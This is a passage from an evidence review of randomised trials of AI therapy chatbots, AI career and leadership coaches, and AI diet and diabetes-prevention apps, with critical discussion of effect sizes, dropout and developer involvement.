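| Depression (PHQ-9) | −0.47 | −0.44 |
| Depression and its effect on daily life (ODSIS) | −0.25 (not significant) | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | −0.37 (not significant) | −0.27 (not significant) |
| Well-being (WHO-5) | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.20 (not significant) |

Minus signs mean fewer symptoms. Both chatbots reduced depression on the PHQ-9 by about 2.5 points more than filling in questionnaires did. The researchers note that this is less than the roughly 3.3 points usually considered meaningful for a patient. Neither chatbot clearly reduced depression on the second scale.

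ChatMind and ChatGPT produced almost the same PHQ-9 results (d = −0.03). But the groups were so small that the 95% interval runs from −0.46 to 0.39, so a medium-sized advantage for either chatbot is still possible. The researchers designed the study as a pilot that could reliably detect only a very large effect. The study gives no reason to prefer the specialised chatbot, but it is far from showing that the two are equally good.

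In this study, people who talked to ChatGPT about their troubles became less depressed than people who did not. The British advice trial had no such comparison, because everyone in it talked to an AI. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers had not planned the comparison as a formal test and only about six in ten participants answered the final survey. (One of the paper's tables lists even more dropouts.) People who liked AI were more likely to stay, which could make both chatbots look better than they are.

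Only 39% of the ChatMind group finished all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. ChatMind required a special access code, which may have put people off, and its sessions were more rigid. In a fairer test of the therapy itself, people would receive more of it.

In an earlier trial of 148 Chinese students, described by Im and Woo, a therapy chatbot called XiaoE reduced depression more than an e-book or a generic chatbot did. The programme lasted only a week, and the generic chatbot may have been less capable than GPT-4o. Therapeutic design may therefore have mattered more when the alternative was worse at conversation.

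### Chatbots compared with human therapists

Direct comparisons with therapists are rare. Liana Spytska's *The use of artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* compared a chatbot called Friend with psychotherapy in 104 women who had anxiety disorders and lived in active war zones in Ukraine. One group got daily support from the chatbot, and the other had three 60-minute sessions a week with a therapist. Anxiety fell in both groups, but it fell more in the therapy group. That group's scores dropped by 45% on one anxiety scale and 50% on another, according to Briefly's *AI vs. Therapist*.

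Three hours of therapy a week is far more than most patients get, so this was a demanding comparison. Friend may also have been a simple system. In ECNP's *Chatbot for trauma*, a developer of a Ukrainian chatbot also called Friend describes a script prepared before the 2022 invasion. If Spytska tested that version, her result is weak evidence about LLMs. The trial also can't show whether Friend did better than nothing, because every woman got some form of help and anxiety in a war zone can rise and fall with the fighting.

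A very small Italian trial found no significant difference between an app alone and traditional CBT. A recent meta-analysis could use the trial's data from only 8 app users and 15 people in conventional care. A study of that size would probably miss even a large advantage for therapists.

Some researchers compare chatbots with therapy indirectly, using effect sizes from separate trials. Angelucci and colleagues note that Mindsurf's effect of about 0.3 falls within the range of 0.2 to 0.6 that reviews report for psychotherapy. This comparison helps readers judge whether the effect is large enough to matter, but it doesn't show that a woman with severe depression would do as well with the app as with a therapist, because the trials differ in their patients, comparison groups and severity of illness. Showing that would require a well-powered noninferiority trial against human therapy, and none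 of the trials here was one.

### What the averages conceal

Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) took a weighted average of the results of ten trials, with 1,301 participants in total, in their meta-analysis *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*. They found a small to medium reduction in depression (d = −0.40, 95% interval −0.62 to −0.17). The average effect on anxiety was −0.03, with a 95% interval (−0.15 to 0.09) that excludes even a small average benefit.

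The type of treatment may help explain the anxiety result. Therapists often treat anxiety with exposure, helping a person face a feared situation step by step, but only one of the ten chatbots included it. Most taught people to question negative thoughts and become more active, which suits depression better.

The depression average is harder to interpret because the trials' results vary so much, which researchers call heterogeneity. Yuan and colleagues estimate that 68% of this variation reflects real differences between the trials and the rest is chance. For example, a trial with 487 adults in Malawi found an effect of −0.07, while one with 63 Chinese students found −0.95. The average of these two results is −0.51 if the trials are weighted equally and −0.17 if they are weighted by number of participants, but neither average describes what happened in either place.

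Yuan and colleagues calculated their overall effect of −0.40 with the standard method for averaging trials, which gives small trials more influence than their size alone would justify when trials disagree. Their separate averages for chatbots that select prepared replies (−0.25) and chatbots that generate them (−0.27) are both closer to zero, which suggests that large trials counted for more in those calculations. An effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation may therefore be a safer guess than 0.40.

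The small trials also tended to report larger effects. This can happen when small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished, though ten trials are too few to be sure. The researchers rate the certainty of the evidence as low. Their prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new, similar trial would probably fall, runs from −1.09 (a very large benefit) to 0.30 (a small harm). So chatbots of this kind help on average, but a particular chatbot's effect on a new group of people could differ widely from that average.

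The −0.40 reflects only how people felt when the programme ended, and half of the programmes lasted four weeks or less. Only four trials followed up with people later, and they did so at different times, so Yuan and colleagues did not calculate a long-term average. The figure therefore doesn't show whether the benefit lasts even a month after the last conversation. The Mexican trial suggests that it can last, but that is one trial of one app.

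Comparisons with waiting lists usually make a treatment look better, for the reasons given earlier. In the meta-analysis, however, the average effect was larger in trials that used a book as the control (−0.53) than in trials with a waiting list (−0.19) or usual care (−0.09, not significant). The difference may have more to do with age than with books, because the participants in four of the five book trials were students or other young people, and effects were larger in young people generally. More than half of the participants in the waitlist trials also came from the Malawi trial, where there was almost no effect. And a book that people barely read is hardly a stronger control than nothing. Because trials differ in these ways, comparing control groups across them is unreliable. It is much better to compare them within a single trial, as Kuta and colleagues did.

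Above all, the average mostly reflects an older technology. Eight of the ten chatbots chose from prewritten replies, and the ten do not include Therabot, Mindsurf or Limbic Care. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* concludes that rule-based chatbots modestly reduce depression, but that trials of LLM-based chatbots have included too few people to provide robust evidence. The Mexican trial has since added considerably to the evidence on LLM-based chatbots. Still, people use far more LLM products for their mental health than researchers have tested in proper trials.

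### What is left when the comparison is stronger

The table arranges the recent trials by what the chatbot was compared with. The effects are on depression, and a positive number means the chatbot did better.

| Chatbot | Compared with | Effect on depression | Developer's involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Waiting list | 0.58 to 0.85, depending on the calculation | The same university built and tested it |
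| Mindsurf | No access for six months | 0.27 to 0.31 | Researchers declare no ties |
| ChatMind | Questionnaires only | 0.47 | Recruited partly through an app from the same parent company |
| Flourish | Waiting list | Not significant | Two researchers work for the company and a third holds shares |
| ChatMind | ChatGPT | 0.03, not significant | As above |
| Limbic Care | Workbook with the same exercises | No significant difference | Several researchers work for the company |

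The effect size for people with symptoms is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.8 when chatbots are compared with no treatment, but close to zero when they are compared with another tool. Differences between the trials could explain some of that drop, but ChatMind's effect was 0.47 compared with no treatment and 0.03 compared with another tool over the same three weeks, with the same participants and questionnaire.

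Therapy chatbots could match ChatGPT and still have a real benefit, since ChatGPT may also help. But the results do suggest that whatever helps is not unique to specialised therapy chatbots. It could be the CBT exercises, the habit of setting aside time to think about a problem, or the feeling of doing something about it. A chatbot may still be a good way to deliver these things, especially since people are more willing to open it than a workbook, though so far the additional time they spend with it has not led to more relief.

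Developers ran or helped to run most of these trials, which is normal for a new treatment because few others have the product, money and motive to test it. But developers can design a trial to favour their product, for example by choosing a comparison group that is easy to outperform. The largest effect in the table comes from a team that tested its own chatbot against a waiting list. The independent trial in Mexico found an effect about half that size or less, though its participants were different. Developers also publish unfavourable results. Limbic's researchers reported that their app did no better than a workbook, and Flourish's reported no effect on depression. The Mexican estimate of about 0.3 is the most trustworthy one for an app compared with nothing, because it comes from a large trial with a long follow-up and researchers who had no stake in the result.

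## Do AI coaches help people reach goals at work and feel better?

An AI coach can help people make somewhat more progress on their goals than they would without support, but there is little evidence that it makes them feel better. In one trial, working adults who set goals with a chatbot made more progress in two weeks than those who had no help, but hardly more than those who filled in a questionnaire. In the first trial to randomly assign people to a human coach, a chatbot or a waiting list, the human coaches reduced stress and helped people reach their goals, while the chatbot had no clear effect on either.

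### What a coach does

Coaching is a series of structured one-to-one conversations that help someone make a lasting change in their work or life. Coaches don't treat illness, and they usually ask questions instead of giving advice. In the British advice trial, by contrast, GPT-4o gave people advice about their careers. Researchers mostly measure goal attainment, or how far people get with goals they set themselves. They may also measure stress, well-being and self-efficacy. The hope is that people who reach their goals will feel more capable and therefore better.

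Human coaching seems to work fairly well. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of randomised trials that found an average effect of g = 0.59 across performance, well-being and goal attainment. But an executive coach in the United States charges about $300 an hour on average, according to *Coaching at Scale* (Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues, 2022), so most people never get one.

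Terblanche and his team tested a much cheaper alternative called Vici, a rule-based chatbot on the messaging app Telegram. Its first conversation with a user follows the GROW model (goal, reality, options, will), which many human coaches also use. For example, a student might type that she wants to raise her average mark from 60% to 68%. The chatbot would ask why this matters, whether it is realistic, what steps she could take and which of them she will commit to. In later conversations, she would report her progress, think about what got in the way and change the plan if necessary.

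People tend to get further with a goal if they write it down and regularly check their progress. A script can prompt them to do both, so a chatbot doesn't need much intelligence to coach people this way.

### Vici helped students reach goals but not feel better

The trial of Vici began in late 2019 with 268 students at a British business school. Half had to use Vici at least once a month for six months, and could use it as often as they liked. The other half got only a fact sheet. Everyone chose two goals and rated their progress each month, then once more three months after the programme ended. Most of the goals concerned their studies, their careers or self-development.

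| Outcome | Vici group, start and final survey | Control group, start and final survey | Clear difference between groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal attainment | 28.1, 43.7 | 27.5, 34.0 | Yes |
| Resilience | 3.3, 3.2 | 3.4, 3.3 | No |
| Psychological well-being | 47.8, 47.3 | 47.1, 47.6 | No |
| Perceived stress | 27.3, 27.7 | 28.3, 29.0 | No |

Only goal attainment improved more with Vici. Terblanche and colleagues had expected well-being to rise too, because reaching a goal should feel good. But in their data, students who made more progress on their goals were hardly any happier and no less stressed (goal attainment had a correlation of 0.09 with well-being and −0.01 with stress), so we wouldn't expect a chatbot that improved only goal attainment to improve their mood much.

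After three months the two groups had made almost the same progress (d = 0.03), but then the control group stalled while the Vici group kept making progress. The researchers give the final difference as d = 0.60, but dividing the gap of 9.7 points by the spread of scores (about 20 points) gives roughly 0.5.

The goal attainment scores are also harder to interpret because of how they calculated them. They multiplied each student's rating of success by a rating of the goal's difficulty, so finishing half of a goal rated 6 for difficulty counts as much as finishing all of a goal rated 3. This gives credit for ambition, but a student's score also rises if she simply comes to see her goal as harder.

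Dropout is a more serious problem. The analysis covered 75 of the 134 students assigned to Vici and 94 of the 134 controls, so the Vici users who remained may have been more determined. Students who used Vici more often also made more progress, but students who are doing well may be more willing to check in and report it.

### Was Vici as good as a human coach?

Two years earlier, the researchers had run a similar trial at the same kind of school with professional human coaches, who gave each student six one-hour sessions over Skype. Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues, in *Comparing artificial intelligence and human coaching goal attainment efficacy*, put the two trials side by side. Final goal attainment was almost identical, at 41.2 with a human coach and 41.1 with Vici. (This paper counts fewer control students than the first one, and its scores for the Vici trial differ slightly.)

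It is fairer to compare each coached group with its own control group. When the six months of coaching ended, students with a human coach were 7.8 points ahead of their controls, and students with Vici were 4.8 points ahead of theirs. Three months later, the leads were 3.4 points for human coaching and 6.1 points for Vici. Vici's lead may have grown because students could keep using it after the human coaching stopped. This continued access is an advantage of chatbots, since it costs almost nothing to provide.

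But nobody randomly assigned students to one trial or the other. Passmore, Tee and colleagues (2025), in *Human coaches and AI coaching agents*, object that the samples differed and that the Vici trial overlapped with Britain's Covid lockdown. The separate control groups partly answer this objection, because the lockdown affected students with and without Vici. But a chatbot that prompts students to keep working may be more useful when they are stuck at home without their usual routine, and the control groups can't rule that out.

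### Human coaches and a chatbot in the same trial

*A randomised controlled comparison of the effectiveness of human and AI chatbot coaching* (de Haan, Terblanche and Nowack, 2026) randomly assigned 114 leaders, nearly all of them managers at an international education company, to three groups in May 2024. The first group had four weekly one-hour video sessions with an accredited coach. The second was asked to spend an hour a week with a chatbot on WhatsApp, and the third waited a month for a human coach.

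The chatbot was partly scripted. A fixed framework kept the conversation on goals, and an LLM, which the researchers do not name, wrote questions and summaries to fit what the user had said.

After the month of coaching, people with a human coach rated their first goal as 65% achieved on average, compared with 55% in the chatbot group and 50% on the waiting list. The table gives the effect sizes.

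| Compared with the waiting list | Human coach | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Success with first goal | 0.63 | 0.20 (not significant) |
| Success with second goal | 0.75 | 0.22 (not significant) |
| Self-efficacy | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Perceived stress | −0.52 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Hardiness (coping with setbacks) | 0.26 (not significant) | 0.08 (not significant) |

The chatbot's one good result, on self-efficacy, probably doesn't reflect a real effect. The chatbot group's score barely rose over the month (d = 0.05), so most of the gap between the groups must have come from a difference at the start or a fall in the waiting-list group. The gap also disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other characteristics.

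The trial shows that human coaching reduced stress and the chatbot did not. It doesn't show whether either made people happier, because participants completed the well-being scale only before the coaching, even though the paper has "wellbeing" in its title.

### How much the comparison proves

The trial is decent evidence that four hours with a good human coach helps, but weaker evidence that the chatbot doesn't. De Haan and colleagues planned the trial to detect an effect of 0.70, about what they expected from human coaching. With fewer than 40 people in each group, they had only about a 30% chance of detecting an effect of 0.33. The chatbot's estimated effect on the first goal was 0.20, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.25 to 0.65, so a worthwhile benefit is still possible.

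The main results also compare each kind of coaching with the waiting list, not with the other kind. On the reported averages, human coaches beat the chatbot by about 0.4 on the first goal and 0.5 on the second, though the first difference could plausibly be zero. A human advantage is still the best guess, but its size is very uncertain. The researchers also did not preregister the trial, meaning they did not publish their analysis plan in advance.

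The two groups also got very different amounts of coaching. People had about five chatbot sessions averaging 18 minutes each, for a total of less than an hour and a half. Twelve of the 37 people assigned to the chatbot never used it, and four of these asked for a human coach instead. Only one of the 38 people assigned to a human coach did not take up the coaching.

The comparison is still fair for an employer deciding what to buy, who needs to know what happens when staff get access, even if a third of them ignore the chatbot. It is less useful to someone who fully intends to use a chatbot and wants to know what it does for people who use it. When the researchers left out those who had not taken up the coaching, the chatbot's effect on the first goal doubled to 0.42, but it was still not significant. That figure may also overstate the chatbot's effect, because the people who kept using it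 were probably keener to reach their goals.

The managers knew that colleagues were getting a human coach, so disappointment might explain some of the result. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Barger in which human coaches spoke to some students through an avatar and a disguised voice, so that the students believed they were talking to an AI. Those students did as well as students who knew their coach was human. This suggests that believing a coach is an AI does little harm by itself, although a convincing avatar is a much better conversation partner than a text chatbot on WhatsApp.

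The results don't really contradict the Vici trial, because students who used Vici had also made no more progress than those without it after three months. The managers' trial ended after about ten weeks, which may have been too early for a chatbot's reminders to help. Still, the human coaches helped within one month. Bias against chatbots probably doesn't explain the results, since Terblanche devised the design framework behind both chatbots.

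A weakness of the evidence on both human and chatbot coaching is that people rated their own success. Their ratings correlated only weakly with their line managers' ratings of the same goals (0.18 and 0.29). People may rate their own progress more generously after a friendly coach has spent four hours with them.

Ratings of the coaching itself are even easier to influence. Passmore and colleagues had 63 office workers rate a single session with either a human coach or Alpina, an AI coach that ran on GPT-4 Turbo. The median rating for goal attainment was 90% with a human and 28% with Alpina. But the human coaches had recruited their own clients, while the people who used Alpina all worked for one company. Nobody could have made much progress toward a goal by the end of one session, so the ratings mainly reflect how people felt about the conversation.

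### A career coach compared with a questionnaire

Schimpf and colleagues ran a larger, preregistered trial of a more modern chatbot, "Leon", a career coach built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Leon asked people about their background, the activities that gave them energy and their priorities, then helped them write three goals for the coming month. The conversation took 22 minutes on average.

The researchers randomly assigned 517 employed adults in Britain and the United States to use Leon, fill in a written questionnaire on the same subjects, or get no support beyond a screen for entering their goals. Two weeks later, participants rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with statements such as "I feel like I am on track with my goal plan".

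| Group | People analysed | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| Leon | 107 | 3.45 |
| Questionnaire | 111 | 3.34 |
| No support | 105 | 3.02 |

Leon's advantage over no support was small to medium (d = 0.33). Its advantage over the questionnaire was not significant (d = 0.08, 95% interval about −0.2 to 0.35), and the questionnaire's advantage over no support narrowly missed significance (d = 0.24). Even the Leon group's average was below the middle of the scale, so the typical person did not quite agree that they had made good progress, though they were only halfway through the month.

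Some of Leon's advantage over no support may come simply from getting people to write down their goals. In the unsupported group, 24 of the 105 people had no written goals on record, compared with none in the Leon group. That is a legitimate benefit, but a form with a required answer might provide it too.

The analysis left out more than a third of the people assigned, and the losses were uneven between the groups. People had to spend at least 20 minutes on the questionnaire, and 53 quit during the first session. Those who stayed may have been unusually persistent, which would make the questionnaire look more effective than it is. Leon's advantage could therefore be somewhat larger than the trial found.

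The groups also pursued different goals. About 40% of the goals that people set with Leon had nothing to do with their careers, compared with 11% in the questionnaire group. Many of these were about fitness or saving money. The difference was partly by design, because Leon was instructed to follow the user's priorities. People who set such goals made about as much progress as other Leon users. Helping with these goals may even be the most useful thing a coach can do for someone who cares more about getting fit than being promoted.

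### Did accountability make the difference?

The paper's title attributes Leon's effect to social accountability, the feeling that you have to answer to somebody for what you do. Schimpf and colleagues cite good evidence that this feeling matters. In a meta-analysis of 138 experiments, prompting people to monitor their progress helped them reach goals (d = 0.40), and helped more when they reported that progress to others. The surprising idea is that people could feel accountable to a chatbot.

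Right after setting their goals, people rated how strongly they felt that the system would hold them accountable for reaching those goals. The Leon group scored 0.51 points higher than the questionnaire group on a seven-point scale (d = 0.43). The researchers then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of Leon's effect on progress came through accountability. Among people in the same group, each extra point of accountability went with 0.29 points more progress. The estimated effect through accountability was therefore 0.51 × 0.29, or about 0.15 points of progress (95% interval 0.04 to 0.31).

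This calculation is valid even though Leon's whole advantage over the questionnaire was only 0.11 points and could easily be zero, because a treatment can help in one way and hurt in another. But it explains a difference that the trial did not clearly find. Leon did make a clear difference compared with no support, but in that comparison the path through accountability was not significant.

The second link is also only a correlation. The researchers randomly assigned people to use Leon, but they didn't randomize how accountable people felt. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and get more done. A good first impression of Leon could also raise both. People who felt more accountable were more likely to say they would recommend the system (a correlation of 0.50), and those who would recommend it also reported more progress (0.30). The accountability ratings may therefore partly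 measure how much people liked the session.

The feeling faded, and after two weeks the Leon group felt hardly more accountable than the questionnaire group (d = 0.09). Perhaps people gradually noticed that nobody was checking. Schimpf and colleagues want future studies to vary one feature of the chatbot at a time. For instance, a study could give two groups the same conversation and tell only one of them that the chatbot will ask about their progress every Friday.

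People were more willing to recommend Leon (an average of 6.8 on a scale from 0 to 10) than the questionnaire (5.5) or no support (4.7), but Leon's users made about the same progress as the questionnaire group. Similarly, people spent far more time on the Limbic Care chatbot than on a workbook but got no more relief. A company that judged its AI coach by user ratings would therefore overestimate how much more it helped than a questionnaire.

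The trial had no measure of well-being. People did rate their enthusiasm for their goals, and that did not differ significantly between the groups.

### AI coaches for employees' well-being

Evidence on whether AI coaches make employees feel better comes mostly from the companies that sell them. Unmind's *How a global consumer goods firm validated AI-powered wellbeing support* describes a three-month trial of Nova, the AI coach Unmind sells, in which 171 employees got either immediate access or a place on a waiting list. Managers with access became more confident about looking after their own well-being and their team's (d = 0.51, p = 0.031). Stress was slightly lower with Nova (d = 0.26) and emotional support slightly higher (d = 0.28), but Unmind calls these "trends", which usually means they were not statistically significant.

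The researchers measured six outcomes, and the company gives no figures for well-being, self-efficacy or productivity. If Nova had no effect and the six measures were unrelated, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about one in four. The small effects on stress and support could be real, since a trial of this size would often fail to detect effects that small, but they fall well short of the company's claim that "AI can work for mental health".

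Promising results from small workplace trials call for caution. William Fleming of the University of Oxford told the Financial Times (2024, *Employers re-examine wellbeing strategies*) that the benefits seen in pilot schemes often disappear in ordinary use. In a survey of 46,000 British workers, he found no difference in self-reported mental health between those who took part in workplace well-being programmes and those who did not. But stressed employees may be more likely to sign up for such programmes, which would hide a benefit.

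Two trials now under way should provide better evidence. In *Human vs. AI Leadership Coaching*, De Vaan, Lobo and Srivastava (2026) of the University of California, Berkeley, plan to assign about 200 employees of a financial company to a certified human coach or an AI coach. They will collect supervisors' ratings of job performance and employees' own reports of confidence, optimism and resilience. The trial runs until July 2027. It has no untreated group, so similar results in the two groups would not show that either kind of coaching worked. It is also too small to reliably detect a difference of less than 0.4 standard deviations.

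Fleming and his Oxford colleague Jan-Emmanuel De Neve are planning a far larger trial, described in Nuffield Foundation's *AI, performance, and wellbeing*. It will test an AI coach over 18 months with 38,000 office employees in 96 countries. Staff will get the chatbot at different times, in random order, so those still waiting can serve as the comparison group. The researchers will track stress, mental health and job satisfaction, along with pay, promotions and resignations, which do not depend on how anyone felt about the chatbot. With so many people, the trial should be able to detect even a very small effect on well-being.

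## Do AI diet and exercise coaches change behaviour and health?

In a year-long trial, about as many people at risk of diabetes reached their health targets with an automated app as on courses with human coaches. But the app was not a chatbot, as it sent notifications and did not hold conversations. There is less evidence on LLM-based coaches, and it is less encouraging. In two small randomised trials, adding an LLM to a diet or exercise app made no clear difference to how people ate or how active they were.

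Health coaching is in one respect easier to test than career coaching, because researchers can weigh people, test their blood and record their movements, and don't have to rely on people's ratings of their own progress.

### An app compared with human-led courses

People with prediabetes have blood sugar that is above normal but below the level for type 2 diabetes. American doctors can refer them to the Diabetes Prevention Program, a year-long course in which coaches teach groups to eat better, exercise more and lose weight. People who completed the original version were 58% less likely to develop diabetes, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025). But Abusamaan, Ballreich and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention*, cite a study in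 which only 2.4% of eligible adults had taken part.

Their paper sets out the plan for a trial of an automated alternative. *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The researchers referred 368 overweight or obese adults with prediabetes at random to either an app called Sweetch or a human-led course, held by video call because of the Covid pandemic.

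People counted as successes after 12 months if they had kept their HbA1c below 6.5%, the level that indicates diabetes, and met at least one of three targets for weight, activity and blood sugar. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past two to three months. The table gives the overall result, followed by a breakdown from the systematic review *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* (Ekwunife, Nauta and colleagues, 2026).

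| After 12 months | Sweetch | Human-led course |
|---|---|---|
| Met the combined target | 31.7% | 31.9% |
| Lost at least 5% of their weight | 16.9% | 20.0% |
| Lost at least 4% and exercised at least 150 minutes a week | 12.6% | 12.4% |
| Lowered HbA1c by at least 0.2 percentage points (only people who started in the prediabetes range) | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| Median activity per week | 211 minutes | 174 minutes |

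(The review's abstract calls the third row the trial's combined outcome, but the combined outcome is the first row.)

The trial tested whether the app was noninferior to the human-led courses, meaning that its success rate was no more than 15 percentage points lower. The app's success rate was 0.2 points lower, and the largest shortfall within the confidence interval was 8.2 points, so the app met this standard.

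A margin of 15 points is generous when only about 32% of people succeed with a human coach, because an app that worked for 17% of people would still fall just inside it. The result is more reassuring than the margin because it makes a success rate below about 24% unlikely, but the app could still be somewhat worse than a human coach.

The trial also had no untreated group, so it can't show how many people would have met the target anyway. The blood sugar target, which 35 people in each group met, accounts for many of the successes and is the easiest to reach by chance. In an earlier trial of a different automated programme, Alive-PD, HbA1c fell by an average of 0.18 points in six months among people who got only usual care, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care*. That is almost the 0.2-point fall that counted as a success in this trial.

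The Alive-PD trial provides some evidence that an automated programme helps. People who got its emails, weekly goals and feedback lowered their HbA1c by 0.26 points, slightly more than the usual-care group, and lost more weight.

According to an editorial published alongside the Sweetch trial, and reported in ConscienHealth's *Can AI Replace Human Coaches for Diabetes Prevention?* (2025), the participants were fairly motivated and comfortable with technology, and the combined target is a stand-in for the outcome that matters, how many people go on to develop diabetes. However, the trial was more independent than most trials of therapy chatbots. Public money paid for it, and although Sweetch's maker was paid to supply the app, the company did not analyse the data.

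### More people started the app, but fewer liked it

Of the people referred to Sweetch, 93.4% started using it, while 82.7% of those referred to a course attended one. Sweetch users also started sooner, after about 11 days compared with 26 for the courses. The gap in uptake could be wider in ordinary practice, because the researchers paid for the courses and paused enrolment when no course was due to start within a month.

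Completion was also higher with the app (63.9% against 50.3%), but this comparison is less fair because the app programme's requirement took much less effort to meet. In the first six months, app users had to use the app in at least eight different weeks, while people on a course had to attend at least eight sessions. Both groups also had to keep going for at least nine months.

The app's higher uptake did not lead to more people meeting the target. Assuming everyone who met the target had started their programme, 34% of those who started the app (58 of 171) and 39% of those who started a course (59 of 153) succeeded. The courses may work slightly better for people who attend them, but people willing to join a weekly class may also be more determined to lose weight.

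A follow-up study of the same participants found that they preferred human coaching. EMJ's *AI-led Diabetes Prevention Programme Proves Unsatisfying for Patients* reports that the human-led courses scored higher on every part of a 30-item questionnaire about how acceptable people found their programme, and that the gap was largest for overall satisfaction. In the app group, 46.5% would have preferred a human coach, compared with 31.5% of the course group who would have preferred the app.

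People liked the app less than the courses but did about as well with it. Their opinions of the programmes were a poor guide to how well they worked, as in the trials of Limbic Care and the career coach Leon.

### How Sweetch differs from a chatbot

Sweetch works mostly in the background. It collects steps, sleep, location and calendar entries from the user's phone, and weight readings from an included digital scale. Users can also log their meals. The software uses this data to try to predict what obstacles the user faces, then selects a notification to help. For example, it might infer from a crowded calendar that someone has too little time to exercise.

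The app then uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. Suppose the app suggests a ten-minute walk just after lunch, and the phone's motion sensor shows that the user went for one. The software counts that as a success and becomes more likely to send similar suggestions at similar times. If the user ignores several of them, it tries something else.

Sweetch and LLM chatbots are both automated and personalised, but Sweetch doesn't hold conversations. An LLM chatbot can discuss whatever the user types, such as a dread of gyms or an argument with a partner about dinner. Unlike Sweetch, though, it usually waits for the user to start and has only the information the user gives it. The trial is therefore good evidence for automated coaching but provides very little evidence about whether asking ChatGPT for diet advice would help anyone lose weight.

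The AI may not have been the useful part of Sweetch. Some of the same researchers later analysed 151 of its users in *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* (2026). Half of survey respondents agreed that the digital scale had helped them reach their goals, and nearly as many said the same of weight and activity tracking. These features can work without AI. Only 29% said the personalised notifications, the app's main use of AI, had helped, though people may not notice what influences them.

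The third of users who opened the app most often, on more than 175 days, had 2.6 times the odds of meeting the combined target compared with the third who opened it least. The researchers warn against reading this as cause and effect. People who are losing weight may open the app more often because they enjoy seeing their progress.

Ekwunife and colleagues describe a more direct test of the personalisation in India, where 1,048 adults received two WhatsApp messages a week for six months. Some received messages personalised by AI, and the rest all received the same messages. Body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) changed by the same amount in both groups, and the odds of exercising for 30 minutes a day were also the same. The study was not randomised, but it found no sign that personalised messages work better.

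### Adding an LLM to a diet chatbot

Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025) tested an LLM in a diet coach more directly in *When LLMs Can't Help*. They started with a rule-based Telegram chatbot that read people's food diaries from the calorie-counting app MyFitnessPal and reported on them, for example by comparing this week's calories with last week's. They then added two features that ran on Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta.

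The first feature rephrased the chatbot's stock messages to make them more varied and natural. The second offered counselling. If a user typed that stress made them overeat, the model would check that it had understood, offer comfort, describe the problem more positively and suggest a next step. The researchers had trained it on about 2,400 descriptions of dietary struggles, paired with about 100,000 supportive replies that experts had checked.

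In May and June 2024, the researchers randomly assigned people to the basic chatbot, one with rephrasing, or one with rephrasing and counselling. Of the 87 people who started, 81 completed the seven weeks. The table shows how much each group changed between the first week and the last. Changes for the diet goals are in percentage points, and a positive number means people's intake moved closer to their goal.

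| Change over the trial | Basic chatbot (26 people) | Rephrasing (27) | Rephrasing and counselling (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calorie goal | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Carbohydrate goal | 2.5 | −0.9 | 6.3 |
| Sugar goal | 2.6 | −0.3 | −3.2 |
| Positive emotions (score) | −0.1 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Negative emotions (score) | −0.1 | −0.9 | 0.5 |
| Days of use per week | −0.9 | −0.6 | 0.2 |

The counselling group seems to have done best on calories and carbohydrates but did worst on sugar. Only one of the 18 diet comparisons (six measures for each of three pairs of groups) was statistically significant, which is about what chance would produce. In that comparison, the counselling group improved more than the rephrasing group on carbohydrates, but it did not improve significantly more than the basic group. The groups did not differ significantly in emotions.

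People with counselling used the chatbot on more days than people with the basic version. But the chatbot offered them counselling every Friday, which gave them an extra reason to open it. The number of messages people sent fell by about half or more in every group.

### Why the laboratory tests were misleading

Both features had looked good in tests before the trial. Twenty people compared the rephrased messages with the originals. They preferred the new version about 65% of the time and found it more natural 72% of the time. For the counselling, the researchers scored several models on how closely their replies resembled the experts' and read samples of the replies. Llama 3 did best overall.

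These tests measured the quality of the text, and a well-written message doesn't necessarily change what people eat. Telling someone in a friendlier way that they ate 300 calories too many yesterday gives them no new information. One of the model's sample replies suggested deep breathing or meditation to a person who overeats from stress. This advice is sensible and close to what an expert might write, but many such people have heard it before.

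The laboratory tests also left out much of what happens when people use a chatbot, because participants read finished messages. Half of the counselling group and 59% of the rephrasing group complained that the chatbot had trouble understanding them, often because of a typo or an unexpected way of writing a date.

The counselling model had no access to the food diaries either, so it gave people who skipped breakfast the same kind of advice as people who snacked at midnight. Users wanted meal suggestions, which the researchers had left out for safety because AI meal plans can contain errors. Some users also disliked having to read comforting messages before they got an answer.

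The paper's title is broader than its evidence. With fewer than 30 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. A larger model that could read the diary might also do better. Everyone in the trial kept a food diary, got reminders and earned vouchers for taking part, which may have left little for the LLM to add. The trial still shows that good ratings for a chatbot's messages are weak evidence that it will help people change their diet.

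In *Comparing Large Language Model AI and Human-Generated Coaching Messages*, Huang, Berry and colleagues (2025) showed 87 adults in a weight-loss trial ten coaching messages, five by an experienced coach and five by GPT-3.5, without saying that AI had written any of them. Participants rated 89% of the human messages and 66% of the AI messages as at least somewhat helpful. The researchers then told the model to be encouraging and empathetic, "with touches of humor", and in a second round participants rated 82% of the AI messages as at least somewhat helpful, compared with 88% of the coach's. They mistook half of the new AI messages for human ones.

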